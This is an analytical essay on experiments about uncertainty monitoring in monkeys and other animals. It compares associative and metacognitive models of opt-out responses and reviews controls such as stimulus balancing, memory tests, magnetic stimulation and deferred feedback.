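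The rival model comes from signal detection theory, a standard framework for modeling decisions based on noisy evidence. It places two criteria, or cutoffs, along the scale of impressions. The model monkey answers sparse when the impression falls below the lower criterion, answers dense when it falls above the upper one, and opts out when it falls in the region of uncertainty between them. For Murph, the best-fitting criteria were at levels 27.1 and 34.2. Smith and colleagues interpret them as confidence criteria, set by an animal that monitors signals of its own uncertainty.

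| | Response-strength model | Two-criterion model |
|---|---|---|
| Free parameters | sensitivity, strength of opting out | lower criterion, upper criterion |
| Best-fitting values | 0.101 and 0.108 | 27.1 and 34.2 |
| Average error per proportion | .019 | .014 |
| Sum of squared errors | .202 | .126 |

An average error of .019 means the predicted and observed proportions differed by about two percentage points. The two-criterion model fit somewhat better, but the difference is small compared with the noise in the data. If the trials were spread evenly, Murph saw each density only about 50 times, so the observed rate of a response he was inclined to make half the time could easily be seven percentage points too high or too low by chance. Smith and colleagues claim only that the metacognitive model fits at least as well as its rival.

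### Why the models agree

Smith and colleagues next fitted the two-criterion model to the response-strength model's predictions for Murph, as if those predictions were another monkey's data. The two models' predictions differed by an average of .0013, or about an eighth of a percentage point, and on a graph one set of points hid the other.

They also simulated 17 monkeys that followed the two-criterion model. One had no region of uncertainty, and the others had wider and wider regions, up to 32 levels. When they fitted the response-strength model to each monkey, the opt-out threshold (the constant *h*) rose with the width of the region along an S-shaped curve. A simple logistic formula accounted for 99.93 percent of the variation.

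A graph of response strength against impression shows why. The strength of answering is high at both ends, where errors are rare, and low in the middle. The strength of opting out is a horizontal line that crosses this curve at two points, and between them opting out is the strongest response. These points divide the impressions exactly as the two criteria do. Raising the line moves them apart, which widens the region of uncertainty.

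The algebra leads to the same place. The model monkey opts out when exp(−*s* × *e*) is less than *h*, which is the same as

*e* > ln(1/*h*) / *s*

With Murph's values, the right-hand side is about 22, so the response-strength model predicts that he will opt out whenever his better answer has more than about a 22 percent chance of being wrong. The impressions that lead him to opt out lie in a single band around the boundary, and the two-criterion model describes the same band by its edges.

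Suppose that impressions scatter around the true density with a standard deviation of five levels and that sensitivity stays at 0.101. Each width then corresponds to one height:

| Width of the region of uncertainty (levels) | Chance of error at its edges | Height of the opt-out threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | .01 |
| 4 | 34% | .03 |
| 8 | 21% | .12 |
| 16 | 5% | .57 |
| 24 | 0.8% | .92 |
| 32 | 0.1% | .99 |

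Murph's fitted values, a region about seven levels wide and a threshold of .108, are close to the third row.

Smith and colleagues call the models mathematically isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, but this is slightly too strong. The response-strength model's two parameters affect its choices only through ln(1/*h*)/*s*, which sets the band's width. The band's position depends on where errors are most common. The two-criterion model can also shift the band to one side, which may account for some of its better fit to Murph. All 17 simulated monkeys had bands centered on level 30, so the simulation never tested a shifted one. But a shifted band would hardly prove metacognition, because a monkey might remember the rewards for one answer better than those for the other, and a modeler could add a parameter for that.

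### What a good fit leaves open

Smith and colleagues argue that associative modelers commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The modelers reason that if an animal's behavior is associative, their model will fit it, and then conclude from the fit that the behavior is associative. This does not follow, because the model could also fit behavior produced by another process.

A good fit does not prove a theory, but a correct prediction is evidence for a theory if its rivals predicted something else. The associative and metacognitive explanations predicted the same curves for Murph, so a psychologist who thought the associative explanation three times as likely as the metacognitive one before seeing the curves should think the same afterwards. For the same reason, the better fit of the two-criterion model does not support the metacognitive explanation either.

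The models' names are not evidence for either explanation. The two-criterion model compares an impression of density with two cutoffs, and none of its terms refers to the monkey's own mind. An animal could set the cutoffs by monitoring its doubt or by learning where answers stop earning rewards. The response-strength model is also open to either interpretation. Its central quantity, *e*, is the chance of being wrong given the present impression, which an animal that monitored its confidence accurately would also track.

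The same ambiguity appears in more recent work. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) simulated populations whose members each made 100 decisions to attempt a task or decline it. Declining earned a reward of 1. Attempting earned a larger reward, *R*, but only if the individual succeeded. Individuals inherited a general inclination to attempt or decline, and a trait labeled "metacognition", which made their estimates of success more accurate but carried a fitness penalty. The trait evolved mainly where difficulty varied a lot between occasions, and where tasks were hard but rewards were high.

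Each individual attempted the task if its estimated chance of success multiplied by *R* exceeded 1, so the decision depended only on the product. Watson acknowledges that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the reward instead of their chance of success, though this would less clearly be metacognition. The simulation helps show when judging a gamble accurately is beneficial, whatever the judgment is about.

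Fitting models can still be useful, as an example from Smith and colleagues shows. According to exemplar theory, an animal learns a category by storing each member it has seen, and it accepts a new item that is similar enough to the stored ones. Because the stored items differ from one another, even a perfectly typical new item can't be close to all of them, so the animal should accept it at somewhat less than the highest possible rate. Macaques accepted the most typical items at close to the highest possible rate. The exemplar model missed the acceptance rates by about ten percentage points for each type of item, and no parameter setting fixed this. The model could fail this test because its assumptions about the animal's memory restrict the behavior it allows. The models of opting out restrict only the shape of the curves, and both allow the shape that Murph produced.

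The associative fits establish the critics' main point, that meeting the usual criteria is not enough to show metacognition, so Smith and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers should drop both models from the theoretical discussion. Jozefowiez and colleagues applied this point to most of the tasks then in use, not only to the one given to the rats. The equivalence of the two models supports the point, but it undermines the critics' further inference that learning did produce the behavior because it could have.

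Smith's own group conceded the main point in its 2009 review, and Beran (2019), a member of that group, wrote that important empirical and theoretical challenges remained.

### Morgan's canon as a tie-breaker

If the data favor neither explanation, comparative psychologists have usually chosen between them using Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. The canon is a preference for the lowest adequate explanation. Morgan ranked instinct lowest, intelligence guided by associative learning in the middle, and reason highest. The canon therefore favors explaining Murph's choices by past rewards over explaining them by self-monitoring whenever both explanations fit.

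Defenders of animal metacognition have also acknowledged the force of Morgan's canon. Crystal quotes the 2009 review by Smith's group as saying that the canon had "seldom had a fatter target" than animal metacognition. But Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, reports that many comparative psychologists consider the constraints Morgan encouraged obsolete.

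Heyes (2012), a psychologist who likes associative explanations, makes the most useful criticism of preferring them by default. In *Simple minds*, she argues that researchers should consider associative learning as a possible cause of every intelligent behavior they observe in animals. Scientists have found it in every major group of vertebrates and in insects, snails and flatworms, and it also contributes to complex human decisions. But she denies that researchers should prefer it by default, and she examines three defenses of that rule.

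Morgan's own defense rested on a mistake about evolution. He believed that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but never the reverse, which would make the lower faculty the safer guess. Heyes credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with noticing that this contradicts another of Morgan's assumptions, that any faculty could grow or shrink independently as species diverged. If so, a species could just as well have the higher faculty without the lower.

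Later defenders also argued that associative learning is so effective that natural selection may rarely favor anything more elaborate, and that elaborate processes may need large brains, which use a lot of energy. Heyes replies, following the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, that such considerations depend on the species. They count against a higher process in an animal with a small brain and a predictable life, but in favor of one in an animal that has a large brain, faces problems the process would help solve, or has close relatives that possess it. A macaque is a better candidate than a rat on most of these grounds. These considerations therefore can't support a rule for all animals.

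The remaining criterion is simplicity, which Morgan himself rejected as a basis for his canon. He thought the higher explanation was often simpler, since it is easy to suppose that an animal thinks as people do. Heyes lists several kinds of simplicity that can conflict. An explanation may have fewer causes or adjustable parameters, require fewer evolutionary changes, put less load on memory, or explain similar behavior in different species by the same process. An associative explanation may be simpler in some of these ways and more complex in others. Sober has also shown that a model in which an animal has beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one in which it has only beliefs about the world.

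Which model of Murph's choices is simpler depends on how parameters are counted. The researchers count two free parameters in each, which makes them equally simple. But only one parameter in the response-strength model makes an independent difference to his choices, compared with two in the two-criterion model. This gives the associative side a simpler equation, but it doesn't show that the process behind the choices is associative. An animal could also follow the one-parameter rule by monitoring its chance of error and opting out when that chance exceeds 22 percent.

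### Parsimony on the other side

Smith and colleagues answer Morgan's canon with another appeal to parsimony. They note that humans and animals produce matching curves, and that monkeys and humans share ancestors and have brain structures inherited from them. They therefore consider it extravagant to suppose that evolution produced two different mechanisms for the same behavior in related species. Nobody, they argue, would propose two mechanisms to explain matching curves from younger and older children. *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey* (2015) contains a similar argument, that controlled cognitive processing is the more parsimonious interpretation given primates' neurological adaptations and flexible behavior.

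Shared ancestry is a reason to expect a shared process, but it doesn't show which process is shared. Humans also inherited associative learning, and Heyes reviews evidence that it shapes human judgments of cause and effect and even the sense of controlling one's own actions. A person might learn to decline middling boxes because they had led to penalties, and also feel uncertain without the feeling causing the choice. Subias and colleagues add that humans may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. They argue that relying on cues should therefore not automatically disqualify an animal, but it also makes humans a less certain standard of comparison. The argument from shared ancestry is even weaker for Natua, because dolphins are much more distantly related to humans than macaques are.

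Smith and colleagues have a better argument, based on the variety of tasks. They complain that whenever an experiment rules out one associative explanation, critics choose another. The proposals have included aversion to certain stimuli, reward history, reward maximization, slow responses and learned associations with dithering. A single capacity to monitor uncertainty would explain results from tests of perception, memory, number and timing.

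Experiments can test the two accounts, so the choice between them need not rest on simplicity alone. An animal with a general capacity should be able to apply it to an unfamiliar problem, while one that has learned a separate cue for each task should have to learn again.

### Predictions that differ

Heyes concludes that researchers can decide between an associative and a more cognitive explanation only by finding where the two predict different results and testing those predictions. Her example is an experiment in which Victoria Horner and colleagues let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colors. One color earned a slice of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a slice for both the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees more often chose the color that fed both, and the experimenters inferred that the chimpanzees were sensitive to others' needs.

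Heyes noticed that the banana came wrapped in noisy paper. A chimpanzee that had learned to like the rustle that came before its own treats would hear it twice after the generous choice and only once after the selfish one. If only the sound mattered, the choice should not depend on who the partner was, whereas a chimpanzee that cared about others might favor relatives and friends. Horner's group looked for such effects and found none, which supports the associative explanation, although Heyes admits that the measure may have been too crude to detect them. She proposes a better test, in which the chooser hears rustling from the next enclosure but can see that the partner gets nothing. The chooser should still prefer the option that produces the extra rustle if it likes the sound, but not if it was choosing for the partner's benefit.

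Murph's curves cannot provide this kind of test because the models fitted to them describe only how a trained monkey divides up his impressions. The explanations differ on how he came to divide them that way. Learning from rewards requires a history of rewards, so an experimenter can change that history and see whether the opt-outs change with it. An experimenter can also occupy the monkey's memory during the task and see whether this impairs opting out more than ordinary answers. Modeling can still help. Subias and colleagues recommend using computational models to predict performance across different tasks and comparing the predictions with what animals do, which is much harder to get right than fitting an existing curve.

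Heyes's standard is the right one, but it works only if each side commits to its predictions in advance. If critics can add a new learned cue after every unfavorable result, or defenders can blame every failure on a poorly designed task, their predictions never differ for long. Simplicity is then a legitimate reason to distrust an explanation that needs a new assumption to fit each experiment. This principle is much weaker than Morgan's, and it applies equally to both sides.

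The associative explanation of Murph's choices does make at least one definite prediction. In the response-strength model, he declines a box at level 30 because his answers to similar-looking boxes have often been wrong. A monkey has no such history with a kind of stimulus for which it has never been rewarded or penalized, so it should have no basis for declining the hard trials in particular.

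## Were the animals only avoiding particular stimuli?

An animal that learns from reward has to link past outcomes to something it can recognize, most simply the stimulus itself. Under the stimulus-avoidance hypothesis, an animal learns which stimuli tend to end in errors and opts out when it meets one. Natua would have been avoiding sounds near 2,085 Hz, and Murph boxes near level 30. Neither experiment could rule this out, because the same tones and boxes were hard every time they appeared.

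A control has to break that link by making each stimulus appear as often on hard trials as on easy ones. Suppose the chance that an animal opts out depends only on the stimulus, *s*. Its rate of opting out on hard trials is then

P(opt out | hard) = Σ P(opt out | *s*) × P(*s* | hard)

The sum runs over all the stimuli, and P(*s* | hard) is the share of hard trials on which *s* appears. The rate on easy trials is the same sum with P(*s* | easy) in place of P(*s* | hard). If each stimulus appears on the same share of easy trials as hard trials, the two sums are equal, and the animal declines easy trials as often as hard ones. An animal that still declines mostly hard trials must be using some other cue.

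An animal still needs some cue to tell hard trials from easy ones, whether or not it monitors its own mind. A control of this kind can therefore only change where the cue comes from, not remove it. Experimenters first made the cue depend on the relation between two stimuli, and then on the animal's memory.

### Two boxes instead of one

Shields, Smith and Washburn (1997), in *Uncertain Responses by Humans and Rhesus Monkeys*, showed monkeys two boxes of lit pixels on each trial. One response was correct if the boxes were equally dense, another was correct if they were not, and a third declined the trial. According to Smith and colleagues, the experimenters kept the task hard by adjusting the size of the difference to the monkey's recent performance. They also mixed trials at several overall levels of density.

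Because of the mixing, the same box can appear in both easy and hard trials. For example, using invented numbers, a box with 1,000 lit pixels could be paired with another box of 1,000, where the correct answer is "same", or with a box of 1,500 or 1,050, where the correct answer is "different". The trial with 1,500 is easy and the one with 1,050 is hard. A monkey that had learned to dislike boxes of 1,000 pixels would decline all three trials equally often.

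The monkeys mostly declined pairs on the border between same and different. Six people also did the task, and their response profile correlated at 0.98 with the monkeys'. Smith and colleagues conclude that no low-level cue could have led the monkeys to decline, because the only relevant cue was an abstract relation between two stimuli that varied a great deal. They add that many species are hard to train on same-different judgments at all.

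The first half of that conclusion holds for any particular density. The word "abstract" is more doubtful, because of a later comparison by some of the same researchers. In *The comparative psychology of same-different judgments by humans (Homo sapiens) and monkeys*, Smith, Redford and colleagues tested the idea that people follow a rule in this task while monkeys judge by degree. Under the rule, a pair is the same only if the person can find no difference. Judging by degree means separating pairs that look similar from pairs that look dissimilar. The results supported this idea.

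If monkeys judge by degree, they place each pair on a single scale according to how different the boxes seem. They have been rewarded for one answer at one end of the scale and for the other answer at the other end, but have often made errors on slightly different pairs. They could then come to avoid slight differences, just as Natua might have come to avoid a 2,085 Hz tone. The experimenters had balanced the densities across easy and hard trials, but they could not have balanced the size of the difference, because a small difference is what made a trial hard.

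A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it could be as high as 0.98 even if one species opted out half as often as the other. Monkeys and people also apparently judged sameness in different ways but still produced nearly the same profile, so the match is weak evidence that they opted out for the same reasons.

### A list of four pictures

In 1998 Smith's group switched to a task whose difficulty depended on memory. *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology* (Smith, 2003) describes the procedure. A monkey saw four pictures one after another, for about a second each. A probe picture then appeared, and the monkey had to respond "there" if it had been among the four and "not there" if it had not. An error brought a long timeout, but the monkey could avoid that risk by opting out.

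Animals and people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so the experimenters knew in advance which probes would be hard. One monkey, Baker, showed this pattern when he answered. The worse he remembered a list position, the more often he declined probes from it. Ten people who took a similar test also declined selectively, after being told to opt out when they could not remember.

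Avoidance of particular pictures cannot explain why Baker declined probes from the second position more than those from the fourth. The experimenters cycled at random through a limited set of pictures. Each picture had sometimes been in the list and sometimes not, and both answers to it had earned rewards and penalties. Some pictures may have been more forgettable than others, and Baker may have learned to avoid those, but the same pictures appeared in every position. Nothing on the screen showed which position a probe had come from.

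Smith infers that the cue was the strength of the memory trace that the probe contacted. A strong trace means the picture was probably in the list, a very weak trace means it probably was not, and an intermediate trace leaves this uncertain. He modeled this with signal detection theory, placing two cutoffs along a scale of trace strength. To find the cutoffs that best matched Baker's choices, he simulated 226,981 monkeys, each with its own pair of cutoffs, for 8,000 trials each.

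A simplified example with invented values shows how the mirror image arises. Suppose trace strengths vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1, and the model monkey opts out whenever the trace strength falls between 0.6 and 1.3.

| Probe | Average trace strength | Opts out | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the list | 0 | 18% | 88% |
| First picture | 1.8 | 19% | 86% |
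| Second picture | 1.2 | 27% | 63% |
| Third picture | 1.5 | 24% | 76% |
| Fourth picture | 2.5 | 9% | 97% |

Among the pictures that were in the list, the model monkey declines most where its accuracy is worst. Its decision rule is the one that fitted Murph's data, except that the scale now measures the strength of a memory trace instead of density. So the fit to Baker's data is no better evidence of self-monitoring than the fit to Murph's was. But the monkey must now be using trace strength, which is not on the screen and can differ between two trials that end with the same picture.

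The design still leaves room for a simpler explanation, because the probe and the opt-out response were available at the same time. A clearly remembered picture may strongly prompt a monkey to respond "there", and a clearly unfamiliar one to respond "not there". A faintly familiar picture may prompt both responses only weakly, so that the monkey opts out by default. Hampton later listed this as "response competition" among the possible sources of an opt-out.

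### Deciding before the test appears

Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) dealt with response competition by changing the order of events. Crystal writes that the design came to be considered the gold standard for showing metacognition in animals. Two macaques did the task on a touch screen.

Each trial began with a clip-art picture for the monkey to study. The picture then disappeared, and after a delay the monkey could touch one symbol to take a memory test or another to decline it. It had to choose before seeing the test. If it took the test, the studied picture appeared along with distracters. Touching the studied picture earned a preferred food, and touching a distracter earned nothing. Declining earned a guaranteed food that the monkey liked less. On forced trials, the screen showed only the symbol for taking the test.

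No pictures were visible when the monkey made its choice, so it could not have been responding to attraction to one picture or conflict between several. The two symbols it chose between looked the same whether it remembered the earlier picture perfectly or had forgotten it. Its choice therefore had to depend on the length of the delay or on something internal to the monkey.

Foote and Crystal also had their rats choose whether to take the test before it began, but the noise the rats had already heard indicated how difficult the test would be. In Hampton's task, the studied picture did not indicate difficulty. Ruling out avoidance of particular stimuli therefore required both an early choice and a balanced set of pictures.

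Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced trials then shows whether the monkey knew anything about the particular trial it was on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after a certain delay a monkey still remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and gets 90 percent of those right. It guesses on the other 40 percent and gets a quarter of those right. When the monkey has to take every test, its accuracy is 64 percent. If it declines whenever it has forgotten the picture, its accuracy on the tests it takes is 90 percent. But if it decides based only on the delay, its accuracy stays at 64 percent however often it declines.

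Crystal reproduces the results of one of the two monkeys. It declined more tests as the delay grew, and it was more accurate on the tests it chose than on those it had to take, above all after long delays, when tests were hardest. The other monkey gained no accuracy by declining. Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, accordingly put the finding in careful terms. They write that it suggests "at least one rhesus macaque" can use its memory to predict whether it would pass the test. (Heyes is the psychologist who thinks researchers should always consider associative learning, so this is not the verdict of an enthusiast.)

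Hampton also ran trials with the usual delay and choice but no picture to study, so the monkeys had nothing to remember. They declined these trials more often than others, which they should not have done if they were relying only on the length of the delay. Subias and colleagues report that macaques in several later experiments also tended to decline after longer delays or when they had seen no sample, so the evidence no longer comes from just two animals.

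The monkey could have noticed the missing picture, though. Every ordinary trial began with a picture, so a trial without one was unusual, and a cautious animal might take the guaranteed food for that reason alone. A better test would remove the memory without changing how the trial began.

### Erasing a memory from outside

David Washburn and colleagues (2010) attempted this in *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain*. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disrupt activity in the brain tissue underneath. They tested one rhesus monkey on a computerized memory task with a divided visual field, in which images appear to the left or right of where the animal is looking. Each image goes first to the opposite half of the brain, so the experimenters knew which hemisphere had first processed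 it and could disrupt that one.

When they did, the monkey recognized fewer images and made significantly more opt-out responses than in the control conditions.

A pulse does not change what was on the screen, so the monkey could not have opted out because of anything in the image. The pulse also does not lengthen the delay. Among the controls on stimulus avoidance, this one comes closest to changing only the memory, and the monkey became less willing to answer as its memory got worse.

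The coil clicks with each pulse, and the animal may feel a tap or a twitch in its scalp. If pulses of a certain kind had regularly led to errors, the monkey could have learned to opt out when it felt one. The important comparison is therefore with equally noticeable pulses that do not stimulate the relevant hemisphere. It is also uncertain whether the pulses erased a memory, as the paper's title states, or kept the image from registering properly. This makes little difference to the stimulus-avoidance hypothesis, because the monkey had seen the same screen in both cases.

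The more serious limit is that only one monkey was tested. Its results can establish that at least one macaque opts out more when its brain has lost information. More trials would make the result for that monkey more certain, but they could not show whether other macaques would do the same, or whether something in its long training had made this one unusually sensitive. This is a practical concern because Hampton's two monkeys behaved differently from each other on a simpler task.

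Magnetic stimulation has since been used on at least two more monkeys. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) describes about 2,300 trials with each of them over 20 days. The experimenters aimed single pulses at a part of the right prefrontal cortex, or gave sham pulses at the same site. They timed the pulses either to when the monkey was judging the stimulus or to when it was betting on its answer. That part of the study tested perceptual judgments, so it does not repeat the memory experiment, but it has the sham pulses, second animal and varied timing that one would want in a repetition.

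### Is a weak memory a stimulus?

Associative theorists have a reply to all of these experiments, which Smith and colleagues set out themselves. Behavior always depends on the functional stimulus, which is the stimulus as the animal perceives it, and never on the objective stimulus, which learning theorists call the nominal stimulus. A rat that presses a bar when it is hungry is responding to an internal state, but nobody considers this metacognition. A slight difference between two boxes or a faint memory can become a cue in the same way. If faint memories have often led to timeouts, an animal can learn to avoid acting on them.

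Crystal's version of the reply is more exact. He and Foote adapted the response-strength model to memory by letting the trace decay exponentially over the delay, *D*:

strength of the trace = exp(−*k* × *D*)

The constant *k* sets the rate of forgetting. Opting out has a fixed strength, *h*, as in the model of Murph, and the animal declines once the trace falls below *h*. With *k* at 0.02 per second and *h* at 0.3, this takes about 60 seconds. After a delay of 100 seconds, the trace has dropped to about 0.14, so the animal declines even if it has never been trained at that delay. It also declines when there was no picture to study, because there is no trace. The model therefore accounts for both the new delays and the trials without a sample. The payoff models also accounted for longer waits, but in a different way.

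Balancing the stimuli does not rule out this model, because the model does not assume that the animal learns to decline under a specific stimulus condition. Crystal therefore calls the model a stimulus-independent hypothesis. Declining always earned Hampton's monkeys food, so they had good reason to find it modestly appealing however the pictures were arranged.

Smith and colleagues accept that every stimulus is internal in some sense, since neither people nor animals experience things in themselves. They reply that the cognitive level of the opt-out response depends on the level of the judgment it accompanies. If an animal reported being unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, they argue, no one would describe that report as a reaction to a stimulus. They concede that whether a judgment of sameness or a search of memory is high-level enough depends partly on one's cognitive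 or associative bias.

They then object to the reply itself. If anything an animal can respond to counts as a stimulus, then a person who skips an exam question because she cannot recall the answer is also under stimulus control, and plain cases of conscious human metacognition would count as instances of behaviorism. Using the word this broadly would also blur what they regard as a profound difference between shrinking from an unpleasant sound and noticing that a memory is dim.

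This is right as an argument about method, but it proves less about monkeys. The derivation at the start of this section shows that an experimenter can balance any list of stimuli drawn up in advance, but never the feature that makes hard trials hard. If critics may always call that feature a stimulus, no possible result could count against their hypothesis. However, a consistent critic can accept the conclusion about the exam question and say that people, too, sometimes decline because answering from a weak trace has gone badly before. Smith himself remarks that researchers on human metacognition have been imprecise about what signal makes people feel uncertain. If that signal is the strength of a trace, people and monkeys may well share it, and what to call its use remains an open question for both.

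Smith and colleagues also suggest that being between two categories is a special condition. A pigeon that presses a bar for food when hungry is simply responding to hunger, but one with a separate response for "I don't know if I'm hungry or not" would be doing something more complicated. This is suggestive, though it depends on whether the separate response indicates uncertainty. If the pigeon makes that response whenever its hunger is moderate, it may just have three responses for three levels of hunger.

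The pigeon case shows a difference between the two memory tasks that is easy to miss when they are discussed in terms of stimuli. In the list task, trace strength determines every response. A strong trace means "there", a weak one "not there" and a middling one an opt-out, so the third response could be one more answer based on the same scale. In Hampton's task, the correct answer depends on *which* picture the monkey remembers, but the choice to take the test depends on *how well* it remembers, whichever picture it was. The monkey has to use a property of its memory that is not part of the memory's content. This is much closer to metacognition, so Hampton's experiment is the better evidence of the two.

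Crystal's model preserves that difference, because the animal's choice in it also depends on the strength of its own memory. He counts the model as non-metacognitive because it works without assuming that the animal knows when it does not know. A defender of procedural metacognition could read the same equation as describing a simple memory monitor. Here the two sides agree about what information the monkey uses, but disagree about how it came to use that information and whether the process should be called metacognition.

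Shea and Heyes propose testing whether animals that succeed on one memory-monitoring task also succeed on a range of new ones. They think such flexibility would be good evidence of consciousness, whereas merely representing a mental state probably does not require consciousness. Even without that conclusion, the test could help distinguish a general capacity from reliance on a cue learned in one task.

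These experiments rule out the possibility that the macaques were avoiding particular tones, densities or pictures because of what had happened after them. They do not rule it out for Natua or the rats, whose hard stimuli were hard on every trial. The macaques may still have been avoiding an internal condition that had gone badly in the past, such as a slight impression of difference or a faint memory trace. Experimenters could test this explanation further, because it requires the monkey to connect each penalty with the internal condition that led to it. That connection may have been easy to make in most of these tasks, where the consequences of an answer followed within seconds.

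## Did withholding feedback rule out learning from reward?

To test whether monkeys had learned from past penalties when to opt out, Smith's group changed what followed each response. In one experiment, they made the opt-out response worth nothing in itself. In others, they delayed the results until the monkey could no longer tell which answer each result belonged to.

### An opt-out that earns nothing

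Natua earned an easy trial by opting out, and Hampton's monkeys earned food, so the animals may have liked the response for its own sake. In *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) monitor uncertainty during numerosity judgments*, Beran, Smith and colleagues (2006) removed both rewards, so that opting out only started the next trial, drawn at random.

The monkeys compared each array of dots with a number called the center value, which never appeared on the screen. It changed between sessions and ranged from 3 to 7. Once the monkeys had learned it, the experimenters added the opt-out response. The monkeys made most of their errors, and opted out most often, on arrays one dot away from the center value.

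Moving the center value also checks for stimulus avoidance. A four-dot trial is hard when the center value is 3 or 5 and easy when it is 7. A monkey that had permanently learned to avoid four dots would have declined them in every session. But because every answer brought an immediate pellet or timeout, a monkey could still have learned a new set of arrays to avoid each time the center value changed.

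In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues described this as the purest opt-out response possible and concluded that the objection from direct rewards no longer applies. In 2019, Smith and colleagues went further, arguing that near the threshold the tendencies to give the two answers are equally strong, so neither can override the other. A response that earns nothing has no strength of its own, so on their view associative theory cannot explain why the animal opts out at all.

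But a response worth nothing can still be the best one available, if the others are worth less than nothing. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the monkey and let a timeout cost it *T*. If its better answer is right with probability *p*, answering is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *T*

Opting out is worth 0, so the monkey does better to opt out whenever

*p* < *T* / (1 + *T*)

A monkey that minds a timeout three times as much as it values a pellet has a *T* of 3 and should decline any trial on which its better answer has less than a 75 percent chance of being right. If it minds a timeout no more than it values a pellet, the threshold is at most 50 percent and it should never decline.

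The numerosity experiment shows that macaques will opt out without being rewarded for it, but they may have done so to avoid timeouts. The monkeys could easily have learned which arrays led to timeouts, because each timeout came straight after the answer that caused it.

### Saving the results for the end of the block

Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) broke up that sequence in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*. They gave two monkeys a sparse-dense task with deferred feedback, which meant withholding all food and timeouts until the end of each block of trials. Each monkey then received all the food for its correct answers, followed by all the timeouts for its errors.

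Suppose a monkey answers five trials in a block, getting the second and fifth wrong, and opts out of a sixth. At the end of the block, it gets three pellets and then sits through two timeouts. It can tell that it made two errors, but not which answers were wrong.

The human participants still declined the hard trials, and so did one of the two monkeys. That monkey kept declining them when the experimenters moved him to new sparse-dense tasks with different overall densities. He saw the difficult boxes in these new tasks only under deferred feedback.

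The monkey did receive some immediate feedback. According to the 2009 review, each new task began with brief periods in which he saw only the sparsest and densest boxes and learned the result of every trial. Some instruction of this kind is hard to avoid, because a monkey cannot guess which densities now count as sparse. But it gave him a history of reward at both ends of the scale, which became important to the associative reply.

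The other monkey may have failed because it relied on immediate rewards to decide when to opt out, or because it coped badly with long stretches of work without food. One monkey's success shows that a macaque can opt out adaptively under these conditions, but not that macaques generally do.

### A monkey that misplaced the boundary

The successful monkey's errors are more revealing than his success. The experimenters sorted the boxes into 26 density bins and counted bins 1 to 13 as sparse and bins 14 to 26 as dense, but the monkey's breakpoint was at bin 9. He therefore tended to call boxes in bins 10 to 13 dense, and got those trials wrong.

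Smith and colleagues compare two bins for which "sparse" was the correct answer and which the monkey declined equally often.

| | Bin 6 | Bin 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when he answered | 95% | 24% |
| Opt-outs | as often as bin 13 | as often as bin 6 |
| Distance from his breakpoint (bin 9) | 3 bins | 4 bins |
| Distance from the true boundary | 7.5 bins | 0.5 bins |

If he had opted out because of past penalties, he should have declined bin 13 far more often than bin 6. Across all bins, Smith and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how often he opted out and how often his answers had been correct. His opt-outs peaked around bin 9 and fell about equally on both sides.

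Reward history would predict more opt-outs at bin 13 even if the monkey could not tell it from bin 14, where "dense" was the correct answer. His record for boxes that looked like bin 13 would then combine the failures in one bin with the successes in the next. If successes and failures mixed evenly, his answers there still earned a reward only about half the time, compared with nearly always at bin 6. Such confusion does matter in the dolphin experiment, where a similar mismatch proves little. Natua also misclassified the hardest Low tones, but they sounded like the 2,100 Hz tone that made up half of all trials, so answering High to such sounds usually earned him a fish.

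The position of the monkey's breakpoint is further evidence that deferring the feedback worked. If he had been learning from the results of hard trials, he should have moved his breakpoint toward the true boundary, since that would have earned him more food. It was more than four bins away from the boundary.

The same numbers are hard to reconcile with the metacognitive explanation, because the monkey's opt-outs were not calibrated at these two bins. If the trials he declined would have gone like those he answered, he gave up about 95 pellets and avoided five timeouts for every 100 opt-outs at bin 6. At bin 13, he gave up 24 pellets and avoided 76 timeouts per 100 opt-outs. An animal that could tell how likely it was to be wrong would not have opted out at similar rates in the two bins.

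A defender can say that the monkey was monitoring his confidence, but that his confidence was mistaken because he had misplaced the boundary. Similarly, a student who has misremembered a rule can feel sure of several wrong answers and hesitate only where the misremembered rule gives no clear answer. This account is coherent, but it gives up the usual argument for metacognition, which is that animals decline the trials they would get wrong. Because correct answers earn the reward in this task, separating opt-outs from reward also separated them from accuracy.

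The monkey's opt-outs did vary with how far a box's density was from his breakpoint. Smith and colleagues describe this as a decisional pattern, with opt-outs between two cutoffs. The description fits well, but as with Murph, the cutoffs could apply to the monkey's impressions of density rather than to the quality of his own judgment.

Even the fit to distance is imperfect. He had only two answers to choose from, so 24 percent accuracy at bin 13 means he answered "dense" on 76 percent of the trials he took. At bin 6 he answered "sparse" on 95 percent. His answers were therefore less consistent at bin 13, although it was slightly farther from his breakpoint. If his opt-outs had depended on how firmly he leaned toward one answer, he should have declined bin 13 more often than bin 6. Two bins are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that the symmetry is exact.

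### From boxes to lines and ellipses

The monkey in the 2006 experiment moved only from one sparse-dense task to another, so he might have carried over something he had learned about density. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) moved people and monkeys through a series of tasks that differed in kind, again with deferred and regrouped feedback.

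A monkey that had learned to judge density might next have to judge whether a line was short or long, or whether an ellipse was rounded or flattened. A longer line may also light more pixels, so a monkey could treat the line task as another test of density. But some of these tasks could not be solved by judging the number of lit pixels. An ellipse, for example, can become flatter without changing its area.

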